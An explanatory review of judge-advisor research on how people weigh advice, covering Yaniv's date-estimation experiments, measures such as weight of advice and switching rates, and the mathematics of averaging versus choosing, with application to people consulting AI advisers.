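# How decision-makers weigh and discount advice: judge-advisor research and what it predicts about people advised by AI

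## The experiment behind the research, and the question about AI advisers

Judge-advisor research is the branch of decision psychology that studies people who hold an opinion, receive advice and must then decide, such as a patient after a second medical opinion or a manager after a consultant's forecast. The person who decides is the *judge*, and the *adviser* is the person, group or machine that offers an opinion but does not decide. Psychologists study the pair mostly with one laboratory procedure, the *judge-advisor system*: the judge makes a first estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The research has recently gained a second use, because people now take advice from AI systems and also give them orders, and how they get from the advice to the order is close to what the procedure was designed to observe.

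### One trial

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked thirty undergraduates, each working alone at a computer, fifteen questions about historical dates, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. Before anyone mentioned advice, the students typed a best estimate for each question in turn, followed by a low and a high estimate far enough apart to contain the true year with a probability of 95%.

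The students learned that there would be a second phase only after their fifteenth answer. They then saw the same questions again, each with their own earlier best estimate and an advisor's. In the sample trial that Yaniv prints, the student's estimate is 1905 and "advisor K" gives 1830. The student could keep 1905, switch to 1830 or enter any other year as the final best estimate. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the student was 36 years too late and K was 39 years too early, but Yaniv never showed the students the correct answers.

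K's advice was a real person's estimate, which the computer drew at random from a pool of 50 that Yaniv had collected for the question in an earlier study. The letter changed with each question to signal that the advice came from someone new. The students took part for course credit or a flat 12 Israeli shekels. They earned one more shekel (about 30 US cents at the time) for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, but nothing for first estimates. A student who did well on all fifteen questions could more than double the 12-shekel fee.

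The student settles on 1905 before seeing K's estimate, so any later move towards 1830 is a fair measure of K's influence. Researchers express this as the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves. The bonus gives the student a reason to use K's advice as well as possible, and doesn't reward stubbornness or politeness. Students get no feedback and a new adviser each time, so they can't learn which advisers are reliable.

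Researchers vary the procedure to suit the question. In two further studies, Yaniv had the computer tailor the advice to each student so that it fell near the first estimate, at a middle distance or far away. In one study the computer picked suitable answers from the pool of real estimates, and in the other it calculated the advice from the student's own number. Real estimates have the same spread of errors that a student would meet by asking classmates, while calculated advice lets the experimenter control the distance exactly but isn't anyone's real estimate. Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, also varied the task, running the procedure with historical dates and with a perceptual task that used patterns of dots.

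The student makes the decision and lives with the result. K can only offer an opinion and cannot stop the student from typing 1905 a second time. The student doesn't need to know more than K to have the final say, since experimenters usually assign the two roles at random, according to a Chinese review of the field, *决策过程中的建议采纳* (roughly, "Advice taking in decision making", 2009).

"Advice" also has a broader meaning in this research than in ordinary speech. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines it as any opinion or information that one person shares with another in the context of a specific decision problem. Jaquiery's wider definition covers any information from a social source, though he grants that in common usage the adviser intends it as advice. The people in Yaniv's pool did not intend to advise anyone.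 He asked them for their best estimate of a date, and their answers became advice only when the computer showed them to another student.

### Where the procedure came from

Psychologists had already studied decisions by watching individuals decide alone or groups of equals, such as juries, reach a common answer. Neither is much like a minister working with her officials or a company director with his accountants. Brehmer and Hagafors (1986), in *Use of experts in complex decision making*, proposed a laboratory model of what they called staff work, in which a decision maker relies on experts.

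Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the two named roles and the term "judge-advisor system" in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt's (2017) doctoral thesis at Göttingen, *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they argued that advice falls between the two older traditions. It involves more than one person, so research on solitary judgment doesn't cover it, and those people have different jobs, so neither does research on groups of equals. Sniezek and Buckley used live participants as advisers. Many later researchers instead showed the judge computer-generated numbers, or answers from a previous experiment, as Yaniv did.

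Once the procedure was in place, Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, asked why people take advice. They trained participants to a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then withdrew the feedback and made advice available. Varying the training let them pair a judge with an adviser of greater or lesser experience, and varying the importance of the judgments let them test whether people rely more on others when a mistake would matter more. They described advice-taking as a mixture of accepting help, improving one's judgment and sharing responsibility. Of these, only improving one's judgment concerns getting the answer right.

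Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) shifted the focus from why people take advice to how much they take, and to how a judge forms an opinion of an adviser over repeated encounters. Three of its studies measured how judges weighted advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Its findings centred on *egocentric discounting*, the tendency to give advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants. This has become the field's best-known result.

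By 2006 there were enough experiments to need sorting. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed them and arranged the variables into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs are whatever is in place before the advice arrives, and Bonaccio and Dalal divide them into features of the individuals, features of the judge and adviser as a unit, and features of the surroundings. The process is the contact between judge and adviser. Outputs are what comes of it. The Suez Canal trial fits into the scheme like this:

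| Part of the scheme | What belongs there | In the Suez Canal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: individuals | The judge's first opinion and confidence; what the judge knows about the adviser | 1905, with a low and a high estimate; the letter K |
| Inputs: judge and adviser as a unit | The number of advisers; whether the judge can do without the advice | One adviser, whose estimate appears whether or not the student wants it |
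| Inputs: surroundings | The kind of task; the rewards | A date with a known answer; one shekel for a better-than-average final estimate |
| Process | The form of contact, from face to face to anonymous | A number on a screen |
| Outputs | The weight of advice; the judge's accuracy and confidence afterwards | The final estimate |

The process row is nearly empty, which is typical. In most experiments, the researcher changes one input, limits contact between the two parties to an anonymous message, and measures how the outputs change. This is a good way to find causes, but as a result, researchers know much more about what a judge brings to a consultation than about the consultation itself.

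### What the procedure leaves out

Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 articles on advice published in management and psychology journals between 2006 and 2020. Of these, 81.8% used laboratory experiments and 22.4% used field data (a few did both). They describe the typical laboratory judge as a student or other layperson who acts as a private individual and spends a few minutes on the decision. The adviser is a stranger whom the judge will not meet again. The stakes are usually a small payment at the end of the session.

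The most obvious thing the experiment leaves out is conversation. The student can't find out whether K remembers the canal from a history lesson or typed 1830 to get to the next question. Advisers can't respond either. Janet Sniezek and two colleagues complained in 2004 that research which looks only at the judge could never explain how judge and adviser work together, and they brought live advisers back into the laboratory. But their advisers wrote their recommendations in a separate room, and the papers were then taken to the judges. In 2017, Treffenstädt knew of no experiment apart from his own in which an adviser could react to how the judge had used the advice.

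Outside the laboratory, an adviser whose advice is ignored may not offer it again. People mostly consult colleagues, relatives and professionals whom they will see again, so ignoring advice can damage a relationship, which the accuracy bonuses used in experiments don't capture. Kämmer and colleagues found this social side of advice in a separate body of work, the field studies of managers and chief executives. In those settings the two parties usually know each other, a decision can involve many steps over several months, and time, status and reputation are at stake. But many of these studies ask people to recall afterwards whom they consulted and how much, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advice from everything else that was happening in the firm.

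In laboratory experiments, the judge seldom chooses whether to hear advice. Only 29.4% of the articles in the review dealt with asking for advice, while 68.5% dealt with using it. In ordinary life, people have to ask for advice before they can weigh it.

Some decisions have no correct answer. Yaniv could pay for accuracy because the canal's opening date is known. A firm that must drop one of two products, or a family deciding whether a parent should move into a care home, has no number to check the decision against, then or later. Researchers can put such a question into the procedure and record how far the judge moves, but they cannot tell whether the move was an improvement. They therefore cannot compare how people use advice with what would have served them best.

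### The question about AI advisers

This research bears on a practical question about AI. Suppose a landlord with a dozen flats tells the AI system that handles her letters to send a formal warning to every tenant whose rent is more than ten days late. It sends four letters. One goes to a man who is in hospital, and another to a tenant who wrote last week to explain that her bank had frozen her account. The system has made no error, because the instruction covered both tenants.

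The owner in this example is the *principal*, the person or body whose instructions an AI system carries out. The letter-writer is an *obedient system*, an AI system that does what its principal instructs without judging whether it should. This is a limiting case, but a useful one because it shows how responsibility for a good outcome falls on the principal. A human assistant might have asked whether the owner really meant the man in hospital, but an obedient system doesn't ask, so anything the owner overlooked affects the result. As such systems become faster and more capable, more depends on the quality of the instruction.

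One proposal is to give the principal a capable AI adviser to consult before she instructs any system, so that the missing question is asked earlier. The adviser would go through the list of late tenants, point out the two special cases and perhaps suggest a telephone call. The owner would then decide, and the obedient system would do as she said. The adviser has no more authority over her than K had over Yaniv's student, so in the experiment's terms she is a judge.

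Whether this arrangement helps depends partly on whether the adviser is right often enough, and about the right things, to be worth hearing. It also depends on what the owner does with the advice. If she ignores it, the letters go out unchanged. If she adopts every suggestion without thought, the adviser is in effect in charge, its mistakes get into the letters as easily as hers did, and her own knowledge of her tenants no longer counts. For the proposal to work, she has to do something in between, preferably giving the advice more weight when it is right and less when it is wrong. Judge-advisor research studies how people actually behave in that position.

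The laboratory trial is an imperfect match for consulting an AI, mostly because it leaves so much out. An AI adviser can explain itself and answer objections. The owner may consult the same one every day for years, which gives her time to form an opinion of it. Some of her questions, such as how lenient a landlord should be, will have no correct answer. She also has to think of asking for advice, which Yaniv's students did not have to do.

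Researchers have begun to put machines in the adviser's place. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, used the judge-advisor procedure to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person oversees an algorithm and adds to its output. A laboratory trial like this ends with the judge's final answer, but the owner of the flats still has to send the letters.

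## Measuring how much weight advice was given

Experimenters have asked judges about canal dates, airline distances and the calories in a boiled egg. To compare how far judges move on such different questions, they need a measure that doesn't depend on years, kilometres or calories. Harvey and Fischer defined the usual one in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

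A judge who first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 118 has moved 18 of the 60 units between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.30. Her final estimate is 30% advice and 70% first estimate (0.30 × 160 + 0.70 × 100 = 118). Some researchers instead report the 0.70, the weight she puts on her own opinion.

The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves, so it can fall even as the judge moves further. A judge who moves 5 km towards advice 10 km away has a weight of 0.50, while one who moves 60 km towards advice 200 km away has a weight of only 0.30. In two experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that judges moved further when the advice was further from their first estimate, but that the weight slowly declined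 beyond a moderate distance.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the final estimate lies somewhere between the first estimate and the advice. People don't always cooperate. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 160, these are some of the possible results:

| Final estimate | What the judge did | Weight of advice | After cutting to the range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
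| 90 | Moved away from the advice | −0.17 | 0 |
| 100 | Kept the first estimate | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | Moved part of the way | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 160 | Adopted the advice | 1 | 1 |
| 172 | Moved past the advice | 1.20 | 1 |

A weighted average of 100 and 160 can't be 90 or 172, so −0.17 and 1.20 aren't really weights. Judges may have sensible reasons for such answers. Someone who knows that the adviser always guesses low might hear 160 and say 172. Others may have mistyped, or thought about the question again and changed their minds.

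If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the trial. The average therefore describes only what people do when they and the adviser disagree. When the advice is close to the first estimate, even a small revision can produce a large weight. For example, if the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final estimate 105, the weight is 2.5.

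Researchers usually change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. According to Schultze and colleagues, such values make up less than 5% of cases, but changing them biases the average. Suppose ten judges ignore the advice and re-enter their first estimates from memory, a little inaccurately. Five land slightly nearer the advice, with a weight of 0.1, and five slightly further away, with a weight of −0.1. The true average is 0, but changing the negative weights to 0 raises it to 0.05, so ten people who ignored the advice appear to have used it a little. Among judges who adopt the advice fully but inaccurately, the same adjustment pulls the average below 1.

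The distortion is sometimes small. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to make forecasts about city services and gave them numerical advice labeled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Cutting lowered the average weight for the human expert from 0.44 to 0.42 and left the other two averages unchanged to two decimal places. Leaving out rounds in which the advice was close to the first forecast never moved an average by more than 0.02. But Liu and Sinchaisri controlled the advice, and nearly all of it was at least five units from the participant's forecast. An experimenter who draws advice at random from other people's answers, as Yaniv did with his historical dates, can't ensure that the advice will be far enough from the participant's answer.

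### What an average hides

A more serious problem is that an average can hide how judges used the advice, even when every individual weight is sound. If 39 of 100 judges adopt the advice completely and 61 ignore it, the average weight is 0.39, the same as if every judge had moved 39% of the way toward the advice, although nobody compromised. Similarly, an average of 0.25 could mean that every judge moved a quarter of the way, or that half ignored the advice and the other half gave it the same weight as their own opinion.

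Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out in 2009 that weights of advice typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. This matters for egocentric discounting because a low average may come from a minority who ignore advice altogether rather than from a general reluctance to move toward the advice.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents a dual-hurdle model, a two-step statistical model that distinguishes between declining advice, adopting it, and compromising.

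In the first step, the judge declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. To get the probability of each response, the model gives compromise a fixed score of 1 and estimates scores for the other two. If declining scores 0.8 and adopting 0.2, the total is 2, so the probabilities are 40% for declining, 10% for adopting and 50% for compromising. The scores can depend on anything the researcher has recorded, such as the adviser's competence or the distance between the advice and the first estimate.

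The second step models how far judges move if they compromise. It describes their weights with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1. One parameter sets the average weight and another sets how tightly the weights cluster around it, and both can again depend on circumstances.

The average weight is then the probability of adopting, plus the probability of compromising times the average compromise. If compromisers move 40% of the way on average, the judge above has an expected weight of 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30. Suppose an experimenter mentions the adviser's good record and the average rises to 0.38. Fewer people may have declined, so that 70% compromised instead of 50%, still moving 40% of the way on average. Or the same people may have compromised but moved 56% of the way. Both changes give 0.38. Someone who wants advisers to have more influence would want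 to know which happened, because a remedy for people who dismiss advice outright may not help those who consider it but move too little.

Himmelstein and Budescu tried the model on data from three earlier studies, including one by Schultze and colleagues, which had found that judges gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimates. Under the model, this happened at the first step, where judges declined such advice. When judges did compromise, they still leaned towards their own estimates, so egocentric discounting appeared in the second step. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first step as low-effort and the second as high-effort, but this is an interpretation, because the model uses only the estimates and does not measure effort. The model also cannot represent weights below 0 or above 1, so researchers who use it still have to truncate or drop them.

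In their 2026 meta-analysis (a joint analysis of many studies), *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was relatively rare, so the imaginary group of 39 adopters and 61 refusers is an extreme case. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. These results come from a conference abstract, which gives no percentages for the three responses and doesn't identify the conditions that make people decline. Himmelstein is a co-author, so this isn't an independent test of his model either.

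### Weights from regression

The dual-hurdle model still starts from the ratio, with its awkward behaviour when the advice is close. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, proposed to do without the ratio altogether. They object that it mixes the thing a researcher wants to explain, the final estimate, with the things that might explain it, the first estimate and the advice. Their alternative keeps the final estimate on one side:

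final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × first estimate + error

The researcher finds the value of w that best predicts the final estimates across all trials, rather than calculating a weight for each trial. Rebholz and colleagues use a mixed-effects regression, which lets w differ from person to person and question to question.

Liu and Sinchaisri show that w in the simplest version of this regression is an average of the weights the ratio gives for individual trials, with each trial counted in proportion to the square of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Of the two trials already mentioned, one has a distance of 2 and a weight of 2.5, and the other has a distance of 60 and a weight of 0.30. Their plain average is 1.4, which describes neither judge. In the regression the first trial counts 4 and the second 3,600, so w is 0.30. Trials with very close advice have little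 effect on w, so there is no need to drop or cut them.

This also means the result mostly reflects how people treat distant advice, which is a drawback if they treat nearby advice differently, as Schultze and colleagues found. Because w is still an average, it is again 0.39 for the 39 adopters and 61 refusers if the advice was equally far from everyone's first estimate.

Regression has a clearer advantage in designs more complicated than one judge and one adviser. With several advisers, researchers can estimate a separate weight for each and assign the remainder to the judge's first estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri used this approach for the rounds in which participants saw advice from both AI systems. Their results imply weights of about 0.37 for the company's system, 0.28 for the personal assistant and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. This approach works only if the advisers disagree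 in varying ways, because researchers could not separate the influence of two advisers who always gave nearly the same number.

*Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization*, a 2023 Tübingen dissertation, points out that regression, unlike the ratio, also works without a first estimate. This is useful because people outside the laboratory often hear advice before they have formed an opinion, and because asking for a first estimate may change how they use the advice. For example, when contributors each correct the previous person's answer, as editors of an online encyclopaedia do, a researcher can measure how closely each answer follows the one before.

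The choice of method can affect the conclusion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore compared how laypeople and experts used the same numerical advice when it came from an algorithm and when it came from people. Rebholz (2023) reanalysed this work with regression weights and found that laypeople gave the algorithm more weight, while experts made no distinction. Himmelstein and Budescu, using the dual-hurdle model, found that both groups were more likely to adopt the advice outright when it came from the algorithm. Both findings can be true, because a few more outright adoptions need not shift the experts' average by much.

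### Yes-or-no decisions

A landlord deciding whether to send a tenant a warning letter can't move 30% of the way towards her adviser's answer, so researchers who study such decisions count answers instead. The *switching rate* is the share of disagreements in which the judge switches to the adviser's answer. The *agreement rate* is the share of all decisions in which her final answer matches the adviser's, whether or not she changed it.

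Suppose the landlord decides 100 cases and hears the adviser's view on each. Her initial answer matches the adviser's in 70 cases, and she keeps all of those answers. She switches to the adviser's answer in 12 of the other 30, so her switching rate is 40% and her agreement rate is 82%. A second landlord initially agrees with the adviser on only 40 cases and switches in 24 of the other 60. Her switching rate is also 40%, but her agreement rate is 64%. A third landlord who starts with 70 matching answers and ignores the advice has an agreement rate of 70%, which is higher than the second landlord's even though the second switched 24 times.

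A high agreement rate is weak evidence that anyone followed the advice, because people may have reached the same answer without it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes the same problem with numerical predictions. A person's final prediction may be close to a computer model's because the person moved towards the model, or because the two were close to begin with. One of the paper's experiments includes the weight of advice to tell these apart. The switching rate makes the same distinction for yes-or-no decisions, but it counts only the cases where judge and adviser first disagreed, which may be few if they think alike.

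Some researchers measure how often people change their first answer separately from how much weight the advice gets when they do. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this approach and found that participants changed their answers at different rates depending on whether the advice came from an AI or from humans. A single average weight of advice would have mixed this difference with any difference in how far people moved when they did change their answers.

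None of these counts would show the change in a landlord who was nearly certain that she should send the letter, heard the adviser's objection, and sent it with serious doubts. The ratio also misses changes in confidence. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice between 5% and 75% away from their own figure. When the advice was closest, they kept their estimate about 80% of the time, which gives a weight of 0. Their confidence also rose most when the advice was closest. They had used the advice as confirmation, but the formula gives them the same score as someone who dismissed it as worthless.

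*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes between revising a single estimate and revising the probabilities one assigns to all the possible answers, and proposes a measure of influence that covers both. Suppose that one of Yaniv's students keeps an estimate of 1905 for the Suez Canal after seeing advice of 1830, but widens the range of plausible years from 1890–1920 to 1840–1920. The weight of advice is 0, although the student now has a much better idea of how uncertain the date is.

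### Whether the weight was right

A weight of 0.30 can be too high or too low. If the true value is 105, the judge who moved from 100 to 118 increased her error from 5 to 13. If the true value is 155, the same move cut her error from 55 to 37, but adopting the advice in full would have cut it much further. Researchers who know the correct answer can compare the errors before and after, as Liu and Sinchaisri did. That shows whether moving helped on a particular question, but one question can't show whether 0.30 was a sensible weight for that adviser, because even a poor adviser is sometimes close.

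Switching rates can hide even larger differences. Suppose the adviser was right in 18 of the landlord's 30 disagreements and she was initially right in the other 12. If all 12 of her switches are among the 18, she ends up with 24 right answers. If she switches only in the 12 cases where she was right, she ends up with none. Her switching rate is 40% either way. To judge how well she used the advice, a researcher has to know how accurate she and the adviser each were, and how their errors were related.

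## How much weight advice deserves

Yaniv's student dated the Suez Canal 36 years too late, and adviser K dated it 39 years too early. The average of their two dates would have been only a year and a half off.

Splitting the difference would have worked because the truth lay between the two guesses. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this *bracketing*, and it is why advice can help even when the adviser knows no more than the judge.

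### What averaging does to two errors

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain the arithmetic of averaging with a true value of 100. If two people estimate 110 and 120, they miss by 10 and 20. Picking one estimate by coin toss would miss by 15 on average, and the midpoint, 115, also misses by 15. If the second estimate is 80 instead, the two errors are still 10 and 20 and the coin toss still misses by 15 on average, but the midpoint, 95, misses by only 5 because the errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

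When both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, the midpoint's error equals the mean of the two errors, which is also the expected error of choosing between them by coin toss. When they fall on opposite sides (bracketing), the errors partly cancel, and the midpoint's error is below that mean by exactly the smaller of the two errors (10 in this example, 36 for the Suez Canal). So the midpoint's error is never larger than the mean, and over a run of questions any bracketing makes its average error smaller. Larrick and Soll note that the same holds for any measure that penalises large errors at least in proportion to their size.

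In Larrick and Soll's experiments, participants often concluded that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the average person. They made this mistake less often when they saw or assumed that the two estimates would more frequently fall on opposite sides of the truth.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though, because a judge doesn't pick between the two estimates at random. She already has her own and wants to know whether moving toward the advice will improve it. If the true value is 100, she said 110 and the adviser says 120, the midpoint makes her worse off. Herzog and Hertwig work out when the midpoint beats her own estimate on a single question. If the adviser is on the same side of the truth, the adviser has to be closer to it than she is. If the adviser is on the opposite side, the adviser's error can be almost three times hers. In this example,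 any advice between 70 and 110 would help her, while advice of exactly 70 would give a midpoint of 90 and leave her as wrong as before.

Two people with unbiased and unrelated errors would bracket the truth, one guessing too high and the other too low, on half of all questions. Real people do it less often. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, and two students' estimates bracketed the true date in only 17.6% of cases. Averaging with a randomly chosen fellow student still reduced error by about 7%. *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) reports a reduction of about 20% in an earlier experiment of Yaniv's, in which students considered one random peer's opinion. The gain depends on the two people as well as on the questions. Soll says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than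 Individuals?* that bracketing requires people with different information, training and approaches to the task.

### The best weight for unbiased estimates

The midpoint is only one way to combine two estimates. Suppose that a judge and an adviser answer many questions and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best weighting of their estimates then depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors, *s*, the spread of the adviser's errors, *a*, and the correlation between their errors, *r*. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

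If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, her final error is (1 − w) times her own first error plus w times the adviser's. The average of its square is

(1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rsa

Raising *w* shrinks the first term, which comes from the judge's errors, and increases the second, which comes from the adviser's. The third term is the price of making the same mistakes. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

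best weight = (s² − rsa) ÷ (s² + a² − 2rsa)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight on advice when the judge's and adviser's errors are independent (*r* = 0). It is s² ÷ (s² + a²), where s² is the variance of the judge's errors and a² is the variance of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's, it is 0.75.

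If the judge's errors have a spread of 20, the adviser's have a spread of 10, and the two are independent, the best weight on the advice is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) at this and other weights, both for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.5.

| What the judge does | Weight of advice | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.5 |
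|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own estimate | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moves 39% of the way | 0.39 | 12.8 | 14.5 |
| Takes the plain average | 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Moves 80% of the way | 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Adopts the advice | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent, a judge who moves 80% of the way to the adviser's estimate does better than the adviser, whose typical error is 10. Her first estimate is only half as accurate, but it contains some information that the adviser lacks.

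She doesn't have to hit 0.8 exactly. Weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both give a typical error of 9.2, and any weight between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as adopting the advice outright. But at 0.39, her typical error is over 40% higher than at 0.8, assuming she gives the advice that weight on every question. If she instead adopts the advice on 39 questions out of 100 and ignores it on the rest, without knowing which ones she got wrong, her average weight is still 0.39 but her typical error is 16.8.

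In the column for a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 300 ÷ 300, so the best weight is 1 and the judge's own opinion adds nothing. This happens whenever *r* equals a ÷ s. Her error is then the adviser's error plus unrelated noise, as though she had heard the adviser's answer earlier and misremembered it. Giving her own opinion any weight would only add that noise.

If the correlation is higher still, the best weight exceeds 1. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 1.18, so the judge should move past the advice. Her errors tend to go in the same direction as the adviser's but are larger, so if her estimate is above the adviser's, the adviser's is probably too high as well. Hardly anyone could know the correlation well enough to use this, but it means that an answer beyond the advice isn't always a mistake.

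### When a plain average does harm

Averaging her estimate with a less accurate adviser's can leave a judge worse off than taking no advice. If their errors are independent, with variances s² for the judge and a² for the adviser, the average squared error of the midpoint is (s² + a²) ÷ 4. This exceeds the judge's own s² when the adviser's error variance is more than three times hers, or equivalently when the standard deviation of the adviser's errors is more than about 1.73 times hers. Herzog and Hertwig's factor of three applies to the two errors on a single bracketed question, whereas this one applies to variances over many questions.

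Correlation between the judge's and adviser's errors lowers the limit. At a correlation of 0.5, a plain average does harm once the adviser's spread is more than 1.30 times the judge's. At 0.85, the limit is 1.08, which may be close to what students face with historical dates. If two people's errors are unbiased and normally distributed, a bracketing rate of 50% corresponds to a correlation of 0, 33% to 0.5, and the 17.6% that Herzog and Hertwig found to about 0.85. The conversion is rough, since errors about historical dates are unlikely to fit these assumptions, but it suggests that a student who averages with a slightly less accurate classmate may gain nothing.

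Advice can improve a judge's estimate even when averaging the two equally would make it worse. If the adviser's error variance is exactly three times the judge's and their errors are independent, the midpoint is on average as accurate as her own estimate, but giving the advice a weight of 0.25 reduces her typical error by 13%. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that when errors are independent, a judge should never completely ignore either opinion, however much the two people differ in accuracy, as long as neither person's error variance is zero or infinite.

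### Errors that judge and adviser share

All of this assumes that neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Yaniv and Milyavsky break an estimate down into the truth, a systematic bias and a random error. Averaging reduces the random error, but it reduces bias only if the two biases differ.

Suppose the judge and the adviser both overestimate by 15 on average, on top of random errors with spreads of 20 and 10. The judge's typical error is now 25 and the adviser's is 18. If the judge moves 80% of the way to the advice, her typical error falls to 17.5, hardly better than the adviser's, because every blend of the two estimates is still 15 too high on average. Averaging a hundred advisers with the same bias and independent random errors would remove almost all the random error, but the result would still be about 15 too high.

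If the adviser tends to guess 15 too low instead, a plain average cancels the two biases and the typical error is 11.2, the same as if neither had been biased. So a judge may gain more from an adviser who is wrong in a different way than from a slightly more accurate one who relies on the same sources as she does. But she can't easily tell which kind she has. An adviser who shares her bias will tend to agree with her, and it is natural to take agreement as a sign that both are right. *Extracting the wisdom of crowds when information is shared* (2019) addresses the same problem in larger groups, where correlated errors limit what anyone can gain by combining opinions.

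### Averaging or choosing

People rarely use a formula to weigh advice, so *Strategies for revising judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) compares two strategies that anyone can use: averaging the two estimates and choosing the one that seems better. Its *PAR model* has three parameters: probability, accuracy and redundancy. Probability is the judge's chance of identifying the more accurate of the two people. Accuracy is the ratio of the two people's average errors, the larger divided by the smaller. Redundancy is the extent to which they make the same errors, measured by the bracketing rate (less bracketing means more redundancy). The model compares averaging on every question with picking one source and sticking with it.

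If a judge misses by 13 on average and an adviser by 10, a ratio of 1.3, a judge who picks between their estimates at random will miss by 11.5 on average. Always picking the better source lowers the average miss to 10, a reduction of 1.5, and picking it with a probability of 75% lowers it to 10.75, a reduction of 0.75. Averaging the two estimates does no better than picking at random on questions where both err in the same direction. When the estimates bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, averaging reduces the expected miss by the smaller of the two errors. If that happens on 35% of questions, and the smaller error on those questions averages about 4.3, averaging does as well as always picking the better source.

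From Soll and Larrick's results for a ratio of 1.3, Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, estimate that choosing the better person and averaging do equally well at a bracketing rate of roughly 35%. Below that rate, a judge who knows for certain who is better should choose, but a less certain judge may still do better to average. If she can only guess, averaging wins unless there is no bracketing at all, in which case the two strategies tie. Choosing therefore beats averaging only when one person is clearly better, the judge can tell which one, and the two people's errors mostly fall on the same side. A shared bias makes choosing more attractive because it makes bracketing rarer.

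In the same paper, Herzog and Hertwig applied the model to people who acted as their own advisers. Basel students estimated 20 percentages, such as the share of the world's adults who can read and write, and later estimated them again. Before the second round, some had to assume that their first answer was wrong and think of reasons why. Their two answers bracketed the truth 22% of the time, and the errors in their worse set of answers were only 1.11 times as large as those in their better set. At those values, even a student who knew which set was better could not expect to do better by choosing it than by averaging the two. Students who simply estimated again bracketed the truth 14% of the time and had an error ratio of 1.12. To beat averaging, they would have needed to identify the better set with a probability between 60% and 80%.

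The model leaves out the possibility that a judge could choose well question by question even when neither source is better overall. Students in the experiment had the chance to do this when they gave their final answers. But on the questions where they did something other than combine their two estimates, only 42% of the students beat the plain average.

Bednarik and Schultze point out that averaging and choosing are only two of the many ways a judge can weight advice. A judge who knows the variances exactly will always do at least as well with the best weight as with either. They then asked what happens when she is wrong about how accurate she and the adviser are. In the example with spreads of 20 and 10, the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the judge's. If she overestimates her relative accuracy and thinks it is three quarters, she will give the advice a weight of 0.57, for a typical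 error of 10.3. Choosing would have been slightly better. She still knows that the adviser is more accurate, so she would have adopted the advice, for an error of 10.

Suppose she overrates herself a little more and thinks the adviser's variance is 1.25 times her own. If she weights the estimates accordingly, she gives the advice a weight of 0.44 and her typical error is 12.0. If she instead picks one estimate, she picks her own, and her typical error jumps to 20. A small change in her opinion of the adviser has little effect on her error if she weights the estimates, but a large effect if she chooses between them.

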